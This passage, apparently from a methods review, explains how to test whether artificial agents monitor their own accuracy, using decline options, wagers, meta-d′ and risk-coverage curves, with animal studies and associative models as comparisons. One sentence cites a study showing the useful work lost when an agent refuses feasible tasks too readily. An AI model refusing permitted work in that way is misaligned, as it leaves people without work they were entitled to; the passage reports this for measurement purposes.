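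A system that works alongside people can decline a case by handing it to a person, so the value of declining, *D*, depends on that person. If the person is right with probability *q* and asking carries a penalty *h*, then *D* is *qR* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *h*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *h*/(*R* + *C*). With a person who is right 95% of the time, *h* = 0.2 and *R* = *C* = 1, the system should hand over whenever its own chance of being right is below 85%. This rule is sensible for deployment but makes a muddled test, because a system might hand over the cases that people are especially good at. Giving the same reward for every handover, whether or not the person is right, removes that possibility. Handovers also have to be scored on cases the system can manage. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs infeasible tasks with feasible ones, which reveals the useful work lost when an agent refuses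 too readily.

A robot can take a second look, like the apes that bent down to check the tubes. Suppose a robot sorts parts by camera and can move the camera before choosing, at a penalty of *k*. If a second look would raise its chance of being right from *p* to *p*′ on average, looking is worthwhile when (*R* + *C*)(*p*′ − *p*) is greater than *k*. With *R* = *C* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, the look has to add more than five percentage points. The evaluator should vary what the robot can know while keeping the scene looking similar, because a robot can easily learn to move its camera whenever something blocks the view. Waiting is also a form of second look. The agents of Wispinski and colleagues could answer whenever they liked while the dots were moving, and they waited longer when coherence was low. They could have done this by waiting until the accumulated evidence reached some level, without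 separately estimating how reliable it was.

The remaining option is to have the agent bet on its answer after giving it. This leaves the primary task unchanged, which is useful when the evaluator does not want the test to affect the answers. The bet can be a choice between a risky and a safe option, with the same threshold as before, or it can be the time the agent is willing to wait for a reward. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, a monkey chose a picture and then kept its hand on it. If the choice was right, water arrived after an unpredictable wait of 5.25 to 11.25 seconds, provided the monkey had not let go. On about a fifth of the correct trials, the experimenters withheld the water until the monkey let go, to measure how long it would wait. Waiting time is a graded measure of confidence,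 whereas declining gives only a yes or no. For an artificial agent, each step of waiting must carry a small reward penalty, or the agent has no reason to let go.

### What retraining does to the claim

Nearly all of these additions require more training, so the evaluator ends up testing a different system from the original. Rewarding a network for declining when it is likely to be wrong can create a signal of error that was not there before. A positive result therefore shows that the retrained network tracks its accuracy, but not that the original did.

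The evaluator can narrow this gap by freezing the original network and training only a small new part that reads its activations and produces the decline. Any information the new part uses must already be present in the original network, although the original may never have used it. This method is close to a probe, so a positive result is evidence that the information was available, not that the original system monitored itself. If the evaluator retrains the whole network instead, they should at least check that its answers on forced trials have not changed.

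During this training the agent can also learn to decline particular kinds of stimuli, as the dolphin may have done with certain tones. The evaluator should therefore withhold some kinds of stimuli from training with the decline option, even if the agent has learned the primary task on them. Leibo and colleagues make a related point about monkeys. Neither monkeys nor agents without language can receive instructions, so both learn a task through long training with rewards, and the results may reflect slow habit learning that an hour-long experiment with people would not involve.

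### Policies that always or never decline

Reward training often produces a policy that ignores difficulty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 (*R* = 1), an error loses 1 (*C* = 1) and declining earns 0.2 (*D* = 0.2). Early in training, the agent is guessing, which earns 0 on average in a two-choice task, so it does better by declining every trial. If it settles on that policy, it stops getting feedback on its answers and cannot improve. This can be avoided by teaching the primary task before adding the option to decline, or by including forced trials, in which the agent must answer, during training. Forced trials made up half of the total in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

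The opposite failure is harder to prevent, because the gain from declining selectively can be tiny. Suppose that half the trials are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 55%. The average reward per trial is then:

| Payoffs | Always answer | Always decline | Decline only the hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1, *C* = 1, *D* = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| *R* = 1, *C* = 0, *D* = 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
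| *R* = 1, *C* = 3, *D* = 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

With the payoffs in the top row, an agent that never declines loses only 0.05 per trial, which may be too small a difference to affect training. The bottom row gives a much stronger incentive but risks the unstable learning that Leibo and colleagues saw with penalties. An agent that learned the primary task first may also give the new action such a low probability that it rarely tries it and never learns its payoff.

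Both failures show up as a decline rate that stays near 0% or near 100% at every level of difficulty. The clearest check is to look at trials with 0% coherence, which have no right answer. The chance of being right on these trials is one half, so with any usable payoffs an agent that has learned the task should decline nearly all of them. A flat rate in between, such as 30% at every level, suggests that the agent is declining at random, perhaps because training encouraged it to try out actions and stopped too early. Song and colleagues judged their network's accuracy against its target when it was taking the sure option between 40 and 50% of the time, which excludes networks that always or never decline.

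As with the capuchins, a flat decline rate does not show that the signal is missing, because training may never have connected it to the decline action. The evaluator should correct the payoffs and train again before reporting a negative result.

### Where to run the test, and who has run it

NeuroGym, a Python library of neuroscience tasks, includes an implementation of the experiment by Song and colleagues. The code listed in NeuroGym's *Environments* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.7 for the sure option, and uses six coherence levels from 0 to 51.2%. The stimuli are short lists of numbers, so training takes little compute, but the agent does not have to interpret images.

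Psychlab, which Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built, puts the agent in front of a simulated computer screen in a three-dimensional game world, where it answers by looking at a target. It came with eight tasks, including moving dots, visual search and a memory test that involves recognising previously seen pictures. None has a decline option, but an evaluator could add one because each task is a script that places images on the screen and attaches rewards to looking at them. The decline option would be an extra image that appears on half the trials and gives the reward *D*.

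Animal-AI is closer to the experiments with tubes and cups. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a walled arena where an agent moves among ramps, tunnels, movable boxes, buttons and reward dispensers. A button that released a small reward and ended the trial could serve as a decline option, and the agent could look for hidden food by walking round a wall. By default, the agent loses a little reward at every time step. This would distort the threshold, but the evaluator could turn the penalty off by setting the time limit to zero. The environment comes with 900 tasks adapted from animal research, and researchers control it from Python. The paper lists DeepMind Lab, the game world that Psychlab runs in, as no longer actively maintained.

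*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) is the most direct use of the animal procedure on agents without language. The researchers tested deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks trained by reward, and vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity. They were rewarded for correct choices and punished for errors, and they could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined and how this varied with similarity. They report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty when making risky decisions. The published work is a one-page conference abstract that omits the sizes of the rewards and punishments, the accuracies and the decline rates. Readers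 therefore cannot determine the threshold for declining, or whether the evidence was limited because the signal was weak or because declining brought little benefit. Similarity is also a public cue, so a decline rate that rises with it is, on its own, evidence of accuracy tracking at most.

The closest adaptation for systems that have language is in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), which tests language models' confidence through their choices rather than their statements. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on 50 earlier questions, then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. It should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below the teammate's. The instructions explain the option, so the models need no retraining. Ackerman first recorded which questions each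 model got wrong, then tested 17 settings of models released in 2024 and 2025. Many delegated the questions they had got wrong more often, even after Ackerman allowed for visible signs of difficulty such as length and topic, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. How hard a question looked often predicted delegation as well or better, and some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. In a simpler game, where models gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error and could pass, their choices depended more on apparent difficulty. When models had to choose between answering and delegating before they could give an answer, which limits response competition, the effect shrank but generally remained. Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer,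 and asks for a different one. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

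## Scoring whether declines track the system's own errors

The simplest score compares a system's accuracy on forced trials with its accuracy on the free trials it chose to answer. In an invented example, an agent with a two-choice task gets 750 of 1,000 forced trials right (75%). On 1,000 free trials from the same mix, it declines 300 and gets 595 of the other 700 right (85%). Had it answered every free trial, it would have got about 750 right. It would therefore have got about 155 of the 300 declined trials right, or 52%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

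An agent that declined 300 trials at random would have got about 525 of the other 700 right, the same 75% as on forced trials. To judge whether the gain of 10 percentage points could be luck, the evaluator computes its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 700) ≈ 0.019

The gain is more than five times this, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The 52% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of nearly 6 points.

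An evaluator who can copy the agent's state and force the copy to answer can measure that figure directly instead of inferring it. If the copies get 155 of the 300 declined trials right, the comparison is 85% against 52%, a gap of 33 points with a standard error of 3.2. The gap is then about ten standard errors instead of five, and the evaluator doesn't need a separate set of forced trials.

Declining more often on hard trials does not guarantee fewer errors. Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, asked people whether a patch of dots contained more red or more green. People skipped hard patches more often than easy ones, but the option to skip did not reduce their error rate. In another experiment, people judged which of two squares flashed more often, and were 82% accurate with or without the option to skip. That result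 is unsurprising, because the scoring favored skipping only when the chance of being correct was below 50%. But when the researchers tripled the penalty for errors, people skipped more and still did not become more accurate.

Al Dowaji and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to skip takes effort. If so, the option to skip made the task harder, which could hide a real gain in accuracy. An evaluator can check for this in an artificial agent by forcing copies of it to answer all the free trials and comparing their accuracy with accuracy on ordinary forced trials.

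### How often the agent declines, and which trials

The gain also depends on how often the agent declines. Another agent might have the same internal signal but decline only the 60 trials on which the signal is weakest. If it would have got 30 of those right, it gets 720 of the other 940 right, or 76.6%. Its gain of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error, so the comparison would miss a signal that it easily detects in the agent that declines more often.

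Psychologists distinguish bias, the overall tendency to decline or express low confidence, from sensitivity, the ability to do so on the right trials. Watson's evolutionary model represents sensitivity as a metacognition trait, *M*, which runs from 0 to 1, and bias as a trait, *B*, which runs from −1 to 1. Each simulated individual can attempt a task that yields *R* for success and nothing for failure, or take a certain reward of 1. It estimates its chance of success with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the true chance, *P*, with a standard deviation of 1 − *M*. It then adds *B* to the estimate and attempts the task if the result times *R* is more than 1.

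With *R* = 2, an individual with perfect metacognition (*M* = 1) and no bias attempts exactly the tasks at which it has more than a 50% chance of success. If its bias is 0.3, it attempts every task above a 20% chance, so it rarely declines, and declines only the tasks it is most likely to fail. An individual with *M* = 0 and a bias of −0.3 declines often and indiscriminately, including 46% of the tasks at which it had a 90% chance.

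Watson let individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, minus a penalty for metacognition. When tasks varied little in difficulty, the population evolved a strong bias and hardly any metacognition. When tasks were easy and well rewarded and Watson fixed *M* at different levels, mean payoffs barely differed because bias evolved to compensate. An agent's total reward is therefore a poor measure of its sensitivity.

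### The type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists use the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate sensitivity from bias. Type 2 measures describe how well a subject tells its own correct answers from its errors, rather than how well it tells stimuli apart (type 1).

The cautious agent in the example would get 750 free trials right, and it accepts 595 of them, for a type 2 hit rate of 79%. It would get the other 250 wrong, and it accepts 105 of those, for a type 2 false alarm rate of 42%. The two rates give one point on a graph, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical.

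A full curve needs a graded response, such as a confidence rating, the time an agent waits for its reward, or the probability its policy assigns to declining. The evaluator uses each level in turn as the cut-off between high and low confidence, calculates both rates, plots them as a point, and joins the points. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trial has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct trials from errors no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

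*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) recommends this area over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which change when a subject merely becomes more or less confident overall. But the area is free of bias only if the response is graded. Yes-or-no declines give a single point, which the evaluator can only join to the corners of the graph. The resulting area is 0.69 for the cautious agent and 0.54 for the bolder one, although their signals are identical.

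Even with graded responses, the area tends to be larger when the primary task is easier. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared people's scores on hard and easy trials in three large datasets. The average area was more than two standard deviations higher on the easy trials. One system can therefore look better at monitoring than another when it is only better at the task.

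### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

The measure called meta-d′ corrects for this by asking how good the confidence is, given how good the answers are. It is built on signal detection theory, which assumes that each stimulus produces a single number inside the observer, the evidence. In a left-or-right task, evidence above some criterion leads to the answer "right" and evidence below it to "left". For each kind of stimulus the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between the two means. The calculation has four steps:

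1. Compute d′ from the answers: d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). Here the hit rate is the share of rightward stimuli called "right", the false alarm rate is the share of leftward stimuli called "right", and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An unbiased agent that is 75% correct has d′ = 0.67 − (−0.67) = 1.35.
2. Imagine an ideal observer whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. For any value of d′ and any bias towards left or right, the theory fixes this observer's entire type 2 ROC curve.
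3. Find the d′ at which the ideal observer's curve best fits the confidence the system actually showed. That value is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence used all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau read a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, applied these formulas to three language models released in 2025. The models classified sentences and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In separate tasks, they judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.31 and a meta-d′ of 2.00, for a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.87. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 2.31 is right about 88% of the time, but GPT-5's confidence was only as informative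 as that of an ideal observer who is right 84% of the time.

| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The two models did equally well on positive and negative sentences, so the gap in meta-d′ there reflects their confidence. On missing words, GPT-5's meta-d′ was more than two and a half times DeepSeek's, but most of that difference came from GPT-5's better answers. The models' ratios of meta-d′ to d′ were much closer, and Servajean and Servajean could not establish that the difference between the ratios was large enough to matter.

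The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ takes extreme values when d′ is close to zero. It also cannot distinguish a noisy confidence signal from a steady signal with a cut-off that varies from trial to trial. It requires a two-choice task, which rules out most image classifiers. Nor does it completely remove the influence of task performance, since Rahnev found that it tends to be slightly lower on easier trials. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrects for performance more than dividing does.

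A ratio above 1 should also make the evaluator suspicious. The cautious agent in the invented example has a meta-d′ of about 1.8 and a d′ of 1.35, a ratio of 1.3. An ideal observer that was 75% correct overall and declined 30% of trials would be 82% correct on the rest, but this agent was 85% correct. A ratio above 1 can be genuine if the system gathers more evidence between answering and rating its confidence, but the more common reason is that the trials varied in difficulty.

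### Scoring within a level of difficulty

Suppose the 1,000 trials in the example consisted of 700 easier ones, on which the agent is right 85% of the time, and 300 harder ones, on which it is right 52% of the time. An agent that answered every easier trial and declined every harder one would produce exactly the figures above. It could do this using only a cue to difficulty, even if it couldn't tell its correct answers from its errors at either level.

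The effect appears in real data too. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged images while a staircase adjusted the contrast. They scored each person on the contrast that person saw most often, then on all the contrasts together. Pooling the contrasts raised the area under the type 2 ROC curve by 0.034 and the ratio by 0.178, but did not significantly change d′. The language-model ratios may be inflated in the same way, because sentences within one task differ in difficulty.

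The remedy is to compute the score separately at each level of difficulty and then average the results. Here are two more invented agents, which decline equally often at each level:

| | Easy trials (500) | Hard trials (500) | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forced trials | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Free trials declined by each agent | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Accuracy on accepted trials: agent that reacts only to difficulty | 90% | 60% | 79% |
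| Accuracy on accepted trials: agent that also tracks its errors | 93% | 65% | 83% |

Both agents beat 75% overall, but only one shows a gain within difficulty levels. That gain is harder to detect, at about 5 points on the hard trials with a standard error of 3.7. The evaluator would need about 2,000 free and 2,000 forced hard trials to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 700 free hard trials if forced copies also answer the declined ones.

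Each difficulty level needs both accepted and declined trials, and both correct answers and errors, to yield a score. If difficulty varies continuously, the evaluator can use a logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depends on both the difficulty and whether the agent could have declined. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* used a logistic regression for the free-forced comparison in two monkeys. A difference as large as the one in that study would arise by chance less than once in ten billion experiments.

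A gain within levels rules out only the cues that the evaluator used to define the levels. Other cues may remain.

### Risk-coverage curves for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers usually plot a risk-coverage curve instead of a type 2 ROC curve. They rank the classifier's answers by confidence and accept them from the top down. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, selective risk falls as coverage is reduced.

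Gogulapati (2026) did this in *ShiftGuard* for a frozen classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and measured confidence as the highest probability the classifier gave to any category.

| Coverage of 10,000 test images | Errors among accepted images | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |

Rejecting the 1,000 least confident answers removed 425 errors, while rejecting 1,000 at random would have removed about 71. The area under the type 2 ROC curve was 0.923. Gogulapati also tried the distance between an image's activations and the average activations for its predicted category, which gave an area of 0.822. Adding this distance to the other signals made the ranking of errors worse.

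These figures pool all ten categories, but the classifier recognised 97.1% of the cars and only 83.7% of the cats. Some of the 0.923 may therefore come from lower confidence about cats in general, so an evaluator should also draw a curve for each category. Answers with equal confidence should be treated as a group. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that some earlier code had put tied answers in arbitrary order, which adds noise because classifiers often give many images a confidence of exactly 1.

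Many papers reduce the curve to a single number, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives far too much weight to a few errors made with high confidence. In one comparison, it gave a better score to the method that was worse both at classifying images and at ranking its errors, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

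They propose dividing the accepted errors by all the images instead of only the accepted ones, and then averaging over coverage. With accuracy *a* and type 2 area *A*, the result is

(1 − *A*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

For Gogulapati's classifier this comes to about 0.0076. With the same accuracy, a perfect ranking of errors would give 0.0025 and a random one 0.035. The formula rewards accuracy as well as sensitivity, which suits someone choosing a product. To find out whether a system tracks its errors, the evaluator should report *A* separately.

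### Networks that always give the same answer

Fleming and Lau's measures assume that difficulty stays roughly constant and that noise inside the observer makes the same stimulus clear on one trial and doubtful on the next. A frozen network that uses no random numbers has no such noise. If the evaluator resets the network's activations between trials, the network gives the same answer to an identical input and makes the same decision about declining every time. Its chance of being right on that input is either 0 or 1, and repeating the trial adds no information, so the variation has to come from another source.

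Matched exemplars are usually the best source. These are different stimuli that look equally hard to the evaluator, such as new clouds of dots with the same coherence and duration, or different photographs of cats of equal sharpness. The network gets some right and some wrong, and the evaluator can check whether it declines the ones it gets wrong. But no matching is perfect, so a cue the evaluator overlooked may still distinguish the stimuli the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

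The evaluator can also add small random noise to an input or to the network's activations to test how stable the network's answer is around one stimulus. But an outside observer can see noise in the input, and adding noise to the activations creates a slightly different system from the one in use.

Some game agents pick each action at random according to their policy's probabilities, but this does not solve the problem. The randomness enters after the network has finished computing, so nothing inside the network could predict which of the resulting choices will be errors. It lowers the score without providing evidence about self-monitoring, so the agent should take its most probable action during the test.

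Measuring how much scores vary between training runs requires training several networks, however many test trials are used. Gogulapati trained one network and estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the scores on thousands of random resamples of the test images. The intervals show how much the scores depend on the choice of images, but not how much they would change with retraining. Traub and colleagues combined 500 bootstrap samples with five training runs for most of their datasets.

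### How many trials

Small experiments often cannot distinguish a modest ability from guessing. One of Loconsole and colleagues' jays, Chinook, chose correctly on 64% of the hard trials it attempted, which was not significantly better than chance. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 64% from chance with 80% probability takes about 100 attempts. Rahnev reached a similar minimum for measures of metacognition by scoring people's odd and even trials separately and correlating the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200.

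These figures are for people who made many errors. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes only about ten errors in 1,000 images, so its type 2 false alarm rate would be calculated from those ten. Servajean and Servajean submitted 20,000 sentences for the task on which the models' d′ was above 3, and 10,000 for each of the others.

With enough trials, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean therefore decided how large a difference had to be to matter, and called a difference practically significant only if its whole 95% interval lay beyond that size. Evaluators of agents without language can do the same, since they can easily run many trials.

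## Explanations that need no self-monitoring

A system can pass an opt-out test without monitoring its own performance, by learning which response brings the most reward given what it perceives. Psychologists call this the associative account, in which learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards lead the subject to decline. They developed it for rats and monkeys, but it fits many artificial agents even better because those agents are trained with reward.

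### Noisy percepts and learned payoffs

In *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) express the account mathematically as the behavioural economic model, which they had built to explain how reward affects animals' sense of time. The model makes only two assumptions. The first is that perception is noisy, so the same stimulus produces a slightly different internal value, the percept, each time it appears. The second is that the subject always gives the response with the highest average payoff for that percept.

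Suppose that response 1 earns an amount of food *A* after stimulus S₁ and nothing after stimulus S₂. The expected payoff of response 1 for a percept *x* is then

*Q*₁(*x*) = *P*(S₁ | *x*) × *A*,

where *P*(S₁ | *x*) is the probability that S₁ caused the percept. Response 2 has a payoff of the same form. Declining has the same payoff for every percept, because its reward does not depend on the stimulus. The subject compares the three payoffs and takes the highest. It needs no estimate of its own accuracy, only a record of what each response has earned.

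Suppose, as before, that a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and declining 0.2. Suppose also that stimuli are spread evenly over a wide range on both sides of the category boundary, with distance measured in standard deviations of the perceptual noise. If the percept lies *x* units from the boundary, the chance that the stimulus is on the same side is Φ(*x*), the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. Declining earns more than answering when the chance of being correct is below 60%, and Φ(*x*) reaches 0.6 when *x* is about 0.25. An agent that maximises reward therefore declines whenever its percept falls within about 0.25 units of the boundary.

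| Distance of stimulus from boundary (*s*) | Trials declined | Accuracy on forced trials | Accuracy on accepted trials | Accuracy if forced to answer the declined trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 69% | 73% | 53% |
| 1 | 12% | 84% | 88% | 56% |
| 2 | 3% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 62% |

This agent meets both usual criteria for metacognition. It declines more often on hard trials, and it is more accurate on free trials than on forced ones, except at the boundary, where there is no right answer.

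The agent also passes the stricter test, which compares trials of equal difficulty. At *s* = 1 every stimulus is equally hard, yet the agent would answer correctly on only 56% of the trials it declines, against 88% of those it accepts. This happens because the noise varies from trial to trial, and a percept that ends up close to the boundary has often been pushed across it. A frozen network without random noise can do the same, because its internal value for one cloud of dots may be less accurate than its value for another cloud with the same coherence. A noisy percept could also explain why Song and colleagues' network was more accurate when it turned down the sure option, even at equal coherence and duration.

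### How well the model fits animals

Jozefowiez and colleagues tried the model on Foote and Crystal's rats, which earned half the usual food for declining and nothing for an error. At first the model predicted that the rats would never decline, because these payoffs put the threshold at exactly 0.5, where answering is always at least as good. The researchers therefore added risk aversion, the well-documented preference of many animals for a certain reward over a gamble with the same average. They modeled it by raising the amount of food to a power *c*, and the best fit was *c* = 0.46. At that value, half the food is worth about 73% of the full amount, so a rat should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 73%.

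The value of *c* was chosen to match how often the rats declined, so the match in overall decline rate is no evidence for the model. But the model also reproduced the rise in declining near the boundary and the higher accuracy on free trials. It even predicted higher accuracy on free trials at every duration, whereas the rats showed this only on the hardest test.

The model had to be extended to explain memory tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues first treated forgetting as noise that grows with the delay, so the remembered value of the sample varies more after longer delays. This version failed because the simulated subject declined more often and then less often as the delay got longer. The noise eventually spread the remembered values so widely that fewer of them fell in the fixed range where declining had the highest payoff. They then let the simulated subject also use the length of the delay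 and learn separate payoffs for each delay. With this change, the range where declining had the highest payoff widened with the delay, and the model again met both criteria.

Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with several delays, which may be too few to learn new payoffs for each. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that the monkeys already had long training with two delays and could have generalised from it. In that experiment, one monkey declined more often after longer delays without becoming more accurate on the tests it accepted, so it may have been reacting to the delay alone. Pigeons show the same pattern. Jozefowiez and colleagues think that elapsed time is so noticeable to pigeons that it masks the memory itself. They prefer this explanation to a lack of metacognition, because an animal that merely lacked metacognition would have no reason to decline more on harder trials.

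They had not applied the model to experiments in which animals look for information. They also expected it to struggle to explain why monkeys carried their betting over from a perceptual task to a memory task, since the two tasks share no obvious stimulus dimension. But they argued that if their model failed, that would not be evidence for metacognition, because another simple model might succeed. In their view, only a model that includes metacognition and fits the data better could provide such evidence, and in 2009 they knew of none.

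Defenders of animal metacognition accept part of this. In *The comparative study of metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) used their own models to show that comparing free and forced trials does not rule out simple aversion to stimuli that have led to errors. They also warned that rewarding an animal for declining makes an associative explanation easier. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) disagree on this point in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, arguing that without suitable payoffs an animal will not choose at all, whether or not it has metacognition. Payoffs explain why any subject declines, so the dispute has to be about what information the subject uses when it declines.

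### Why the objection is stronger for trained agents

The behavioural economic model is a hypothesis about how an animal chooses, but much of it is a description of how reinforcement learning trains an agent. Many training methods estimate the expected reward of each action in each situation, which machine-learning researchers also call *Q*. Other methods make an action more probable when it has led to more reward than usual. If either method works well, the agent learns to decline whenever declining brings more reward on average.

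Jozefowiez and colleagues had to assume risk aversion to explain the rats' choices. This assumption is usually unnecessary for an artificial agent, because a reward of 0.5 enters its calculation as exactly half of 1. A monkey in the laboratory might also use an ability to monitor its uncertainty that evolved for finding food or avoiding predators, but a network trained only on moving dots has been shaped only by the rewards of that task. The network may also have practised declining on thousands of stimuli just like those in the test.

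Training would lead us to expect such an agent to pass, so a pass is weak evidence for anything beyond accuracy tracking. But this does not show that the agent lacks self-monitoring. Suppose one agent declines when its percept is within 0.25 units of the boundary, and another estimates its own chance of being right and declines when the estimate is below 60%. In the worked example, they decline the same trials and earn the same reward, so reward training favors neither. Training therefore explains why an agent declines, but not which of these calculations it performs.

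### Two models that fit the same monkey

In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) built the kind of model Jozefowiez and colleagues had asked for, one that includes metacognition, and argued that its success proves nothing. They used data from a rhesus macaque called Murph, which had judged whether a box on a screen contained few or many lit pixels in about 3,000 trials. The correct answer was "sparse" for the sparsest 30 of the 60 density levels and "dense" for the other 30. Murph got food for a correct answer and a timeout for an error, or could decline and go straight to the next trial. It declined most often near the middle of the range.

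Smith and colleagues fitted two models to the 180 proportions that described this behaviour (three responses at each of 60 levels). Both models assumed the same noisy perception, and each had two adjustable parameters.

In the associative model, errors weaken the tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense", so both tendencies fade towards the middle of the range, where errors are common. Declining is equally attractive across the whole range. The simulated monkey gives whichever response is strongest. The model has two parameters, which set how steeply the tendencies fade and how attractive declining is.

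In the metacognitive model, the monkey monitors its uncertainty and sets two confidence criteria on the density scale. It answers "sparse" below the lower criterion and "dense" above the upper one, and declines in between. The model's parameters are the positions of these criteria, estimated at levels 27.1 and 34.2.

| | Associative model | Metacognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 2 | 2 |
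| Sum of squared errors over 180 proportions | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| Average error per proportion | 0.019 | 0.014 |

When fitted to the monkey's data, the metacognitive model had a summed error 37.5% lower than the associative model's. Yet when Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the summed error was only 0.0011. They also used the metacognitive model to simulate 17 performers, from one that never declined to one that declined over more than half the range, and fitted the associative model to each. Declining became more attractive in the associative model as the simulated performers declined over a wider range. A single smooth curve relating the two quantities accounted for 99.93% of the variation.

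In the worked example, the payoff for answering falls as the percept nears the boundary, and it is lower than the constant payoff for declining when the percept is between −0.25 and 0.25. Those two crossing points can also be called confidence criteria. Both accounts use the same rule, which is to decline when the percept falls between two values, and they differ only in where the values come from. The metacognitive model may fit Murph better only because its two criteria can move separately, which lets the range of declining sit slightly off-centre.

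The shape of a decline curve is therefore no evidence for either explanation. Smith and colleagues describe the usual mistake as affirming the consequent. If a monkey's behaviour is associative, an associative model will fit it, but a good fit does not show that the behaviour is associative. An evaluator makes the same mistake by fitting a confidence model to a network's declines and concluding that the network has confidence.

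Smith and colleagues' conclusion that such models should have no place in the debate goes too far if it includes models that make different predictions about other data. They give an example from research on categories. The theory that animals store every example of a category separately predicts that they will hesitate to accept even a perfectly typical new item. But a macaque accepted such items about as readily as possible, and the theory's predictions were off by around 10 percentage points per type of item. A decline curve cannot separate the two explanations in this way, but an experiment that changes the stimuli or the task might.

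In one such experiment, macaques did the sparse-dense task while a second task took up some of their attention. The second task disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the "sparse" and "dense" answers. If declining were a learned reaction to the stimulus like the other two responses, the second task should have affected all three about equally. Many artificial networks have no equivalent of divided attention because they perform the same amount of computation on every input, so an evaluator may not be able to repeat this experiment on an AI system.

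### Should the associative account be the default?

When associative and metacognitive explanations fit equally well, many psychologists prefer the associative one. They often appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule from the 1890s against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. Jozefowiez and colleagues write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition. According to Smith and colleagues, journal editors and reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the data, and one eminent colleague said that seeing such a fit was a conversion experience.

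Smith and colleagues argue against preferring the associative account. Psychologists have used decision criteria for uncertainty since the nineteenth century, so that account is no better established. It is also no simpler, because the two models have the same number of parameters and its defenders have had to propose new cues, from aversive stimuli to response times to wavering movements, as experiments ruled out earlier ones. A single system for monitoring uncertainty would cover perception, memory and the search for food. Finally, people and monkeys produce almost identical curves in some of these tasks and share much of their evolutionary history, so separate explanations for the two species would be needlessly complicated.

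The last argument has a weakness even for monkeys. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept that the same explanation should cover monkeys and people, but suggest that it may be the associative one for both. The argument does not work for artificial agents, because a network has no common ancestor with people, and a similar curve may only mean that both respond sensibly to similar payoffs.

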